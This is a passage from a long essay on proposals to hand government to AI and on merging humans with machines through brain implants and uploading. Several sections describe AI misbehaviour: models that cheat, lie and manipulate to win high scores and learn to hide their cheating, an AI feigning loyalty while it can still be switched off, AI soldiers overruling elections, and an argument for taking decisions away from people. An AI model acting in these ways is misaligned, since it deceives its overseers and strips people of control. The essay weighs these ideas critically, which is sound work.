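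Even so, anyone who rejects his first model has to say who should command AI soldiers instead. A country could refuse to build them, or keep enough human troops that no coup could succeed without their help. Both policies are much harder to maintain if a hostile neighbour doesn't follow them.

### A president, a parliament and a god

In the second model, AI systems govern as well as guard. Alexander worries that honest AI soldiers might protect corrupt politicians, who would use AI propaganda to frighten voters and then reward their friends. He therefore imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. In his hypothetical 2028 election, the ballot lists four American politicians and Claude 10, which is smarter than all of them, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with you on more issues than they do. He points out that white people who voted for Barack Obama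 can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them.

Many readers will suspect that Claude 10 has a hidden flaw. Alexander thinks this avoids the question, since machines already do many things without human failings. He is entitled to an idealised example, but this one assumes knowledge that real voters would lack. It is most useful for separating opponents who would vote for Claude 10 if they could be sure of its character from those who would still refuse. The second group needs an objection that doesn't depend on hidden flaws.

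The third model gives every citizen an AI delegate, which they might train by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a pundit they mostly agree with. The delegate votes as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating, and the citizen can override it. Because delegates would read each bill in full, they would help with a weakness of direct democracy, which is that voters can be misled about what they are voting for. Alexander complains that special interests in California try to sneak misleading proposals past voters, and he gives the invented example of an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on its sponsors.

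It is harder to say what a delegate should do when it disagrees with the person it represents. Suppose a woman wants less immigration, but her delegate concludes that she would want more if she had studied the evidence. If it votes for more, she will probably feel that it has stolen her vote, but voting for less would ignore the better-informed version of her that it was supposed to represent. She can override the delegate, but only on votes she notices, and a parliament can pass hundreds of bills a year, with thousands of amendments.

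The fifth and most extreme model is called "God". In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks he favours this model, though she isn't certain. It goes well beyond the idea of the state as a service provider, because a customer asks for a particular service and doesn't hand over decisions about everyone's affairs.

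### What "AI 2040" would hand over

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a more limited transfer and sets a date for it. The group calls its scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries track down the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They let AI systems reach the level of the best human minds by the mid-2030s and then pause. Those systems spend years under heavy guard, working on alignment and most of humanity's other problems. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, humans hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy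 layer" for themselves.

An American president and China's leader would therefore still make day-to-day decisions. If either tried to stage a coup or launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. Alexander reasons that once AI is aligned, the main remaining dangers come from badly behaved humans.

This is much less than letting an AI arrange the world as it sees fit, and few people would miss a president's power to start a nuclear war on a whim. But the border between the two layers is unclear. Suppose Congress voted in 2055 to take the missiles back. Congress might consider that a policy decision, while the AI might see it as the start of the misrule it was there to prevent. Whoever could settle that disagreement would have the real power, and that would probably be the AI, since it would control the missiles.

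The scenario also lets the AI systems decide when to build superintelligence. They start soon after the transfer, although Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems ask for that long. He treats the timing as a technical question about safety, but it would also determine how long humans remained close in ability to the most capable minds on Earth, and many people would want a vote on that.

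*AI 2040* also assumes unusually wise American leaders. One reader of the announcement argued that a real government would be more likely to seize the AI companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. If so, the plan could fail at the start by creating the concentrated human power it aims to prevent.

### Being right and being in charge

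Some people would refuse to be governed by Claude 10 even if they were sure of its character. They could draw on an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made against rule by human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Your doctor may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to make you eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

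Estlund's argument applies just as much to a brilliant human, so it is not the nationalism that Alexander suspects in his critics. It also allows some forms of AI government. If Claude 10 won a fair election, its authority would come from the voters rather than from its intelligence. The argument is an objection to an AI that took office because it was wiser, or stayed after the voters wanted it gone.

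In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects Estlund's starting point. The blogger argues that, on several plausible views, the quality of a government's decisions matters more than who makes them, and that AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The essay compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct moral theory and act on it. In the second, they find a compromise among reasonable theories. In the worst, humans keep governing as they do now. The blogger guesses that the second and third futures are each worth less than a tenth of the one before, so human control would produce less than 1% of the value of the best future.

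Those figures are guesses, and they depend on the blogger's view that nearly all value is lost unless someone answers some very hard ethical questions correctly. Alexander wants AI rulers to serve human interests, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants them to follow the moral truth even if people dislike it. The blogger's example is a world crowded with lives barely worth living, which humans in control would probably refuse to create even if it turned out to be best. Most people would probably see this as a reason for humans to keep the decision, but the blogger sees it as a reason to take the decision away from them, which is the step Estlund rejects.

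The essay suggests a compromise in which present human values govern nearby space and AI systems pursue the greatest possible value farther away. Most people would keep what they care about, as long as the AI systems kept to the agreement.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) raises a different worry, that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked and she lives as she pleases only with his permission. On Pettit's account, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them, a condition he calls non-domination.

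A defender of handover can reply that an aligned AI would be unlike a human master. A slave has to flatter her owner and watch his moods, but nobody would need to flatter the AI, which would have no moods to fear. This removes much of what is bad about being a slave. But Pettit argues that people must be protected by their own control over power, not by the goodwill of whoever holds it. He doesn't think every law dominates the people it binds, since citizens can share control of their laws. An AI government might likewise avoid dominating people if they could amend or remove it, but one they could never remove would dominate them even if it were perfectly kind.

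John Danaher applied a version of Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By algocracy he means government by algorithm, and he was thinking more of the systems that public bodies already use than of a godlike AI. He worries that such systems can make better decisions in ways people can't follow or take part in. If an official refuses a man's claim for disability benefit, the man can ask for the reason and argue with it. He has little to argue with if the reason is a statistical pattern across forty million files. A newer system could write him a clear explanation, but it might not describe how the system reached the decision.

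Danaher considers resisting these systems or accommodating them by helping people understand and work with them, but he doubts that either would succeed without giving up other things people value in public decisions. His argument also poses a problem for Alexander's milder models, because AI delegates would negotiate with each other too quickly and at too great a length for any voter to follow.

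### The dispute of November 2026

A few weeks after Alexander's essay, AI company leaders were publicly arguing about handover. In early November, Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". The Straits Times also reported him saying that curing cancer in exchange for giving up all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

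Neither man named Anthropic, but many people thought they meant it. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some of the company's employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

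The report is reasonable evidence that some employees hold this view, though it doesn't show how many. Its evidence about Amodei is more mixed. He told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give humans orders. He had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Most of these remarks concern particular jobs. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to government when it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. But he was describing one possibility, and Mills also quotes him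 as saying that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He denied that he wanted AI to govern and accused his critics of confusing that idea with letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He said he had mixed views on automating such tasks. It could save many lives, but he might want limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a slower pace where people would lose their jobs too quickly. He added that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even when AI does them better.

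Amodei then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He argued that they praise human agency while selling much the same products as Anthropic. A rival could rebut this fairly easily by naming an important task that it had decided to leave to people. Amodei himself cited Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, despite the threat of legal sanctions, and claimed that no other AI company had done the same.

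The executives all had something to gain from looking like defenders of humanity. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their opening-day price on the day of the post. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of giving up control would feed a public backlash. This doesn't show that anyone was insincere, but an executive risked very little that month by speaking in favour of human control.

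Amodei's distinction between doing a task and governing works well at the extremes, such as an AI that adjusts a patient's ventilator and one that sets the national budget. In the *Newsweek* article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) observes that the industry is finding the two questions harder to separate. For example, if a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, choosing between them is both a life-critical decision and a judgment about whose life comes first. An elected health minister could write the rule and let AI apply it. But if the minister approved whatever rule the AI drafted because nobody in the department could improve on it, it would be hard to say that people were still governing, even though they held the office.

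### Whether anyone has a better plan

Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge, and he thinks the critics of handover don't have one either. He considers every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. He believes most AI leaders know people don't want a handover, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope wiser AI systems will help them find an answer, an approach he summarizes as "The Plan is No Plan". In *AI #195*, the week before, he had invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it.

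The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Barak accepts that people would quickly lose control on the present path.

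That leaves the option of not building superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that people can slow it down but not prevent it. Alexander gives several reasons why a pause could not last for generations. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's chips, and a cheating government could use those to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually do what now takes a data centre the size of a city.

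These difficulties are serious, but the United States and China would have to overcome most of them anyway to carry out the plan. They would have to inspect each other's data centres for more than a decade and then give up final control of their nuclear weapons. If they trusted each other enough to do that, they could probably keep the inspections going for a while longer.

The lack of an alternative is not a good justification for handover, and Mowshowitz doesn't offer it as one. A starving town may be wise to surrender to the army besieging it, but the siege doesn't give the army a right to rule. The AI developer who told Teslo he saw no other option was also helping to build the technology that, in his view, left people without one.

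### Who would have agreed to it

Teslo's main objection is that she can't see where most of humanity would give its consent. Claude 10 answers this best, at least for the United States. A constitutional amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the AI would then have to win an election.

*AI 2040* has a weaker answer. The United States and China make the agreement, and other countries join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", getting access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return. The two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese can't vote their government out. Most people have no say over nuclear weapons now either, but this plan would make their exclusion permanent, and a permanent arrangement needs more consent than a temporary one.

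The plan also relies on AI forecasters to convince voters and politicians that its policies will work. If the forecasters are as trustworthy as hoped, this would be an improvement on most campaigns. But people would still be agreeing to give AI systems power largely on the advice of AI systems, so they would have reason to want a second opinion from an independent source.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI could come to govern without anyone announcing a handover. Governments would give digital minds political rights, and once those minds were the majority, they would make nearly all the decisions, as Shulman and Bostrom foresaw. With 10 billion humans and 1 trillion digital minds, humans would have about 1% of the vote. The blogger argues that this follows the liberal tradition, and that denying such minds rights would disenfranchise far more beings. If digital minds are conscious, that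 is a strong argument for sharing power with those that already exist, but a much weaker one for creating a trillion new voters. Humans who agreed to the first thousand might reasonably say that they had not agreed to the rest.

Even unanimous consent to AI rule would not cover people born later. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. A generation that permanently handed over power would be giving up its grandchildren's freedom as well as its own.

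### Whether people could take it back

Bentham's Bulldog compares letting AI govern to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to politicians. The comparison leaves out that voters can remove those politicians at the next election. It would fit an AI president with a fixed term, a Congress and courts quite well, and it would also fit AI delegates whose votes people could override. It would fit a godlike AI only if that AI chose to step down when asked.

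Alexander's soldiers are a harder case, because they are useful only if they resist some human orders. Suppose 60% of voters choose a party that promises to replace the AI army with one that obeys the president. If the soldiers comply, a popular tyrant can get rid of them. If they refuse because the voters have been deceived or the change would end democracy, they have overruled an election. Designers could require two votes several years apart to give people time to reconsider. But somebody would still have to judge whether the second vote was fair, and if the soldiers did, they would again be able to overrule an election.

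The blogger's "no lock-in" condition requires the AI systems to be willing to revise their own values when they meet good arguments. This does not solve the problem, because people could still be unable to remove a ruler that often changed its mind, and they might have more reason to want it removed.

Taking control back from AI also requires people who know how to govern. After forty years of AI government, a country might have the legal right to run its own treasury but nobody who had ever done it. To keep the ability to take control back, a government would have to keep training human officials and let them run things from time to time, even if this led to some worse decisions.

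### Whether anyone could check

Teslo asks how people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent, and at present they can't. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes training methods that produce models which pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main training methods, thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

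*AI 2040*, to its credit, takes this seriously. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's team, argues that about a decade of slower and more transparent development would allow time to solve alignment. During that time, no one would have to trust the AI systems. Guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor each other. The best result would be a new, more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment people could prove. A proof would be a great advance, but it could show only that the system met a written definition of alignment. People would still have to judge whether the definition was right.

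Bentham's Bulldog would rely more on a record of good behaviour. AI systems would first have to do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise on the most important decisions for a period. Such a record is informative, but it can't rule out rare betrayals. If an AI made 10,000 decisions without a betrayal, a standard statistical rule would put the betrayal rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. For a government that makes a million decisions a year, that could still mean 300 betrayals a year. The rule also assumes that later decisions resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true of an AI that is pretending to be loyal, because it has a strong reason to behave well while people can still switch it off.

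The blogger's preference for morally reflective AI makes checking even harder, because such a system should sometimes reach moral conclusions that people reject. If it concluded that most farms should become server halls, people would have to work out whether it had made a moral discovery or gone wrong. The two could look the same to them, and human opinion would be less help in telling them apart the more original the system's moral thinking was.

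Better science might one day resolve these doubts, but Estlund's and Pettit's objections would remain because they apply even to a ruler whose good character nobody disputes.

### What people would still decide

Under *AI 2040*, people would keep most of ordinary politics. They could argue about schools, taxes and the almond growers' water, and could get these things wrong. With AI delegates, they could take back any decision they had the patience to make themselves. Under a godlike AI, they might control only their private lives, though these could be very good. A woman could choose her friends, her religion and where to live, and never worry about rent. Teslo doubts this would be enough. She describes people who are kept comfortable in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and she finds few satisfying answers to how they would remain useful to one another once AI did all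 the work.

How much people would miss politics depends partly on temperament. Many people who can vote don't, and a parent whose child has leukaemia would probably give up voting forever in exchange for a cure. Others have gone to prison for the right to vote, mainly because taking part in government was a way of being treated as an equal. An AI that kept the final say could not give them that, even if it gave them everything else.

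On Alexander's view, the state exists to help people fulfil their goals. If governing themselves is one of those goals, an aligned AI would return many decisions to them, including some it expected them to get wrong. It might let a town build its bridge in the wrong place, for example. Pettit would point out that the town was choosing only with the AI's permission. Few people object when parents treat a sixteen-year-old in much the same way, because in a couple of years she will no longer need their permission, but people under a permanent AI ruler would always need its permission.

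## Merging with machines

Some people who don't want AI to replace or govern humanity hope to merge with AI instead. If humans and machines joined, there would be no rival to fear and no ruler whose permission people needed. A woman with an AI system wired into her brain might worry no more about it turning against her than about her left hemisphere doing so.

### The case for joining

Sam Altman argued for merging with machines in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about each other. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario", and guessed that humanity would otherwise serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

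Altman used the word "merge" very loosely. He thought the process had already begun, because people's phones directed what they did and social media determined how they felt. He said it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Friendship with a chatbot would not remove the conflict he feared, because friends can fall out. Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman also assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

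Musk's argument for Neuralink is mostly about speed. He has often said that people with smartphones are already cyborgs of a kind, but can send information to their machines only as fast as their thumbs can type. He hopes a much faster link will let humans keep up with AI. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, says Neuralink's immediate aim is to help people with severe neurological injuries and diseases, and its long-term aim is to connect human cognition with AI.

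Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whom Google hired in 2012, gives dates for this merger in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will travel through the brain's blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of our thinking, to remote computers. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. The general idea is much older. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds it in the work of the scientist J. D. Bernal and in another essay by Samuel Butler, who had called for war on the machines.

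Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay from about early 2024, describes a milder version of merging that might need only headphones and headsets that read brain activity, not surgery. It compares AI to writing, which changed how people think by letting them look at their own thoughts. The essay argues that people will probably have to augment their brains to keep up with what AI unleashes, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work.

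Any of these plans would be an escape only if the person who merged survived the process and still cared about roughly what she cared about before. She would also have to be able to compete with AI systems that have no human part.

### What brain implants do now

In 2026, brain implants let a few dozen paralysed people control computers. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported in November that Neuralink could begin the kind of large trial that American regulators require before a company can sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by then, but Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still experimental and does not cure paralysis. According to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants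 control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute. In a different trial, described in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman whose implant uses more than 400 electrodes to turn her attempts at speech into words. Neuralink's rival Synchron paused trials of its newest implant because of a faulty cable, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that studies of these implants are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

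These devices are a long way from merger. They read a person's attempts to move or speak and pass them to a computer, while the person's brain does the thinking. A few hundred electrodes can record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and 40 words a minute is much slower than ordinary conversation. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to do better by connecting to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes. The company raised $250 million in January (Bowden, 2026, *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*), but it is still at the research stage.

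### Adding to the brain

Nobody doubts that today's patients survive getting an implant. In 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person with a Neuralink device. Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" in *The Merge*, a magazine profile that shares its title with Altman's essay. Arbaugh can play chess by thinking about where he wants the cursor to go. When several of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain a few weeks after the operation, he lost control of the cursor until the company changed its software. Losing this tool was serious, but Arbaugh himself was unharmed.

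A real merger would be harder to undo. Suppose a woman's implant starts by reminding her of names. A few years later it drafts her letters, then weighs her decisions, and by the time she is ninety it does nearly all her thinking. She has used her own neurons less and less, and many have died. She still answers to her name and tells the same stories about her sister, but switching off the implant would now disable her as badly as a massive stroke.

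The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging of this kind could amount to suicide. One reason is that nobody knows whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, a woman who replaced the parts of her brain responsible for consciousness with chips would stop experiencing anything, even if her implant kept producing the stories. Schneider's other reason would apply even to conscious chips. A person can survive a lot of change, but perhaps not an unlimited amount, and someone choosing a set of upgrades can't tell which one would replace her with a different person.

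Schneider doesn't claim to know where that limit is, and she doesn't object to devices like Arbaugh's. Her argument is about risk, so it should worry a healthy forty-year-old who wants an advantage at work more than someone with a fatal brain disease, who has less to lose.

### Replacing it a little at a time

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, is more hopeful about gradual replacement. In *The Singularity* (2010), he imagines a man called Dave. Every month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, so after 100 months none of the original is left. Throughout, Dave keeps going to work and behaves as he always has. It would be odd to say that any one operation turned him into someone else, and if he survives each one, he survives all hundred.

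Chalmers had already argued that Dave would stay conscious. Because the circuits respond just as the neurons did, Dave's behaviour never changes. If his consciousness vanished all at once, a single operation would have taken him from a full inner life to none. If it faded, there would be a month when he saw only dull pink but sincerely insisted that the tomato was bright red, although nothing was wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe. But the argument assumes that circuits can copy everything about a neuron that affects the rest of the brain, and Schneider doubts that we can learn much about real chips from imagining perfect ones.

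Even if Dave stays conscious, a series of small steps doesn't prove that he survives. Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing your cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty. No single operation seems to turn you into someone else, but once all your cells have been replaced, the woman who leaves the hospital has Garbo's face and memories instead of yours.

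Dave's case is better than this because his memories and character never change. But then his memories and character seem to be what keeps him alive, while the slowness of the operations seems only to reassure us. If surgeons could safely replace Dave's brain over 100 months, it is hard to see why doing it in 100 minutes, or even one second, would kill him. And replacing a whole brain in one second is very similar to scanning it, destroying it and building a copy.

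Nicholas Agar thinks people with such doubts should refuse to upload themselves. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God's existence because they have much to gain if they are right and little to lose if they are wrong. If a computer can't have a mind, anyone who uploads herself dies. If it can, she gains something, but people able to upload will also have superb medicine, so they could expect long, healthy lives without it. Agar concludes that the extra benefit is not worth the risk of death.

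Agar's conclusion depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose a woman could expect 100 more good years in her body or 1,000 as an upload. If she cared only about the number of years, she should upload if her chance of surviving the procedure was better than 10%. To defend his conclusion, Agar would have to say that the extra 900 years would be worth much less to her, or that nobody should gamble with a life that is already going well.

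### One scan and two survivors

Copying a brain makes it much harder to say whether the person survives. Hans Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's "mind children", thought a person was a pattern. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he says that if the pattern survives, so does he, and "The rest is jelly." On this view, a good enough copy of someone's brain is that person.

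Suppose a clinic scans Ruth's brain, destroying it in the process, and then starts a program that has her memories. The program phones her daughter and asks about the dog. Many people would say that Ruth had survived, and Moravec would agree.

If the clinic used a scanner that did no damage, the program would wake up as before, but Ruth would still be sitting in the chair. She would not be comforted if a nurse told her that the procedure had succeeded and that he would now dispose of the original. The program is the same in both cases, so if it isn't Ruth in the second, it is hard to see how it could be Ruth in the first. The only difference is that Ruth is still in the chair, and who someone is shouldn't depend on whether someone else is sitting in another room.

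In a third version, the scanner destroys Ruth's brain and the clinic accidentally starts two programs, one in Lisbon and one in Osaka. Each has all her memories and is equally sure of being her. They can't both be Ruth, because then they would be the same person as each other, and within a week one has learned some Portuguese while the other has quarrelled with her daughter. There is also no reason to choose one over the other. So it seems that neither is Ruth and that she died in the scanner. But in the first story one program was enough for her to survive, which would mean that she died here only because the clinic started a second one.

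People have tried to avoid this result in several ways. In the 1950s Bernard Williams, the defender of loyalty to humanity, considered a similar case in which two living men both seem to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. He concluded that memories alone could never make anyone Fawkes, even if only one man had them. On his view, Ruth dies in every version that destroys her brain. On David Lewis's view, two people shared Ruth's body all along, and the scanner separated them. This is logically consistent, but it means that the number of people in a classroom in 1975 can depend on a clerical error in a clinic fifty years later.

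Parfit's answer, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was that Ruth should care less about the question. In ordinary life, being the same person goes together with having the same memories, intentions and character, so people don't have to ask which they care about. Copying separates identity from these psychological connections. Parfit argued that the connections are what matter, whatever causes them, and that identity matters only because it normally comes with them. On this view, Ruth is as strongly connected to the woman in Lisbon as she would have been if there were no copy in Osaka. She has therefore lost nothing worth having through the mistake at the clinic, even if we say that she no longer exists.

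Parfit applied the same reasoning to the undamaged Ruth in the chair. If she were going to die in a few days, he would say her situation was about as good as ordinary survival, since her copy would live on. Most people find this very hard to accept, and someone could share Parfit's view of identity and still think Ruth is right to be frightened. She can expect to feel her own last days, but not what the copy experiences after that.

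On Parfit's view, survival comes in degrees. This matters for mergers that keep changing people, because Ruth's upload might be strongly connected to her in its first year and hardly at all after three centuries. The New Atlantis argues that a robot with perfect memory and new senses would be related to the person it came from roughly as an adult is to a baby she can't remember being, so uploading might be the death of the self. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support that conclusion, since nobody thinks that babies die by growing up. It fits Parfit's view better, because a baby who could look ahead might care little about the adult's concerns.

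*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks a similar question about the species, which is whether humanity would count as extinct if no biological humans remained but software copies of human minds kept running. It leaves the question open. If none of the copies is the person it came from, uploading everyone would mean replacing them, even though those who chose it expected to survive.

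### Whose aims the added part would serve

Whether a person survives is a separate question from whether her values do. A man who joins a cruel sect lives on but loses his kindness, while a woman who dies may leave her values to her children. So even if Ruth woke up safely in Lisbon, we still wouldn't know whether people who merged with machines would go on caring about what humans care about.

Much depends on who decides what the machine part is for. In Brown University's trial, a language model already corrects the letters that the implant reads by predicting which words are likely. This is a great help to someone who can't speak, but relying on what people usually say might turn an unusual sentence into a usual one. As these systems improve, they could contribute much more than spelling. Hyperdimensional looks forward to AI that can detect the half-formed connections behind an essay and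 write it in seconds, and that might express what a user wants better than she can. She would then have trouble telling whether it had discovered her opinion or supplied it. She can compare a suggestion on a screen with what she thinks, but a suggestion from an implant might feel like her own thought.

The companies describe the connection as carrying intent from the person to the machine. In the announcement reported in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, OpenAI says brain interfaces could give people "a more direct way to express intent", and that it will work with Merge Labs on AI models. A link that also carried thoughts back to the brain would give the model's makers an influence that no advertiser has had. An update could make a user slightly fonder of the company, or slightly less inclined to cancel. Altman's essay contains an unintended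 warning about this. As evidence that the merge had begun, he said that algorithms already shaped people's feelings, and he admitted that he found them very hard to resist.

Uploads would be even more dependent on other people. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical essay from July 2026, raises the question of who would own the computers they ran on. It asserts that rich technologists would keep everyone else out, but this is more a judgement of their character than an argument, and expensive technologies have often become cheap. Ownership would still matter even if everyone could upload. A hosting company might shut down an upload who quarrelled with it, which is more power than a landlord has over a tenant who can move out. On Pettit's account of freedom, that power would make her unfree, however kind the company was.

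This makes it doubtful that merging avoids the choice between controlling AI and ceding control to it. If the added part has no aims and does only what the person asks, she is in control, but it can act only as fast as she can approve. If it has its own aims and is much smarter than she is, it controls her. They can be partners only if they share aims, and getting a powerful AI to share a person's aims is the alignment problem. According to Torres, people who hope to merge usually plan to build an aligned superintelligence first and merge with its help. If so, they can't also rely on merging to make AI safe.

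### Choosing to want different things

Even if the machine part served its owner faithfully, her new abilities might change what she wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this kind of choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she asks readers to imagine that they can become vampires. All their friends have done it and say that life is wonderful, that they no longer miss garlic or sunlight, and that nobody who hasn't tried it can understand. The friends may be telling the truth, but becoming vampires has also changed what they like. A person deciding whether to join them can't know what it will be like for her, and she can't decide by asking what she wants now, because becoming a vampire would soon change that.

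The same would be true of people who had merged and recommended it. A grandmother might value reading to her grandson more than anything else in her week. After the merger she could absorb a library in an evening, and she might find his stories unbearably dull. Before merging, she would consider this a terrible loss, but afterwards she might not mind at all. It isn't obvious whether her earlier or later view should decide.

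Paul suggests that people can choose rationally if they ask whether they want to find out who they will become. That seems reasonable for having a child, her main real example, because so many people have done it and most of them have kept their friends and much of their personality. Nobody has yet gone through a radical merger. People could learn more by merging in small steps, occasionally taking the device off for a month to consider how it had changed them. This would work only while they could still take it off, and only if they were willing to do so after coming to love it.

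Agar objects on similar grounds to radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything people can do now. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argues that much of what we value is valuable from a human point of view, and that radical enhancement would cut people off from it. He compares the change to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented duplicates who urge everyone else to stop resisting. The duplicates' contentment doesn't reassure the audience. If a woman became a million times cleverer, as Kurzweil expects people to, she might be just as content but no longer find her husband's conversation interesting.

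One reply is that people often outgrow things they loved. A boy who loses interest in model trains does himself no wrong, and Bostrom would add that enhanced people might discover pleasures and friendships beyond anything humans can imagine. But a boy usually grows into concerns that the adults around him already share, and his parents can recognise the result as a good life. Radically enhanced people would have no such adults to judge how they had turned out. Agar's objection is therefore strongest against sudden and enormous change. He does not object to modest enhancement, and a merger that raised memory and concentration to the level of the most gifted humans would still let the grandmother enjoy the bear.

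### What happened to the chess teams

Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI partly so that it doesn't leave them behind. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander argues from the history of chess that merging wouldn't work for long. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For about ten years afterwards, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Then the programs improved until the human no longer added anything.

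A human partner helps only by overruling the program, so her value depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose it makes a bad move one time in 20, and she catches half of these but also spoils one good move in 50. In 1,000 moves she corrects 25 errors and introduces 19, so the team is better off with her. If the program improves until only one move in 200 is bad, she corrects two or three errors and introduces about 20. She plays no worse than before, but the team would now do better if she never overruled the program.

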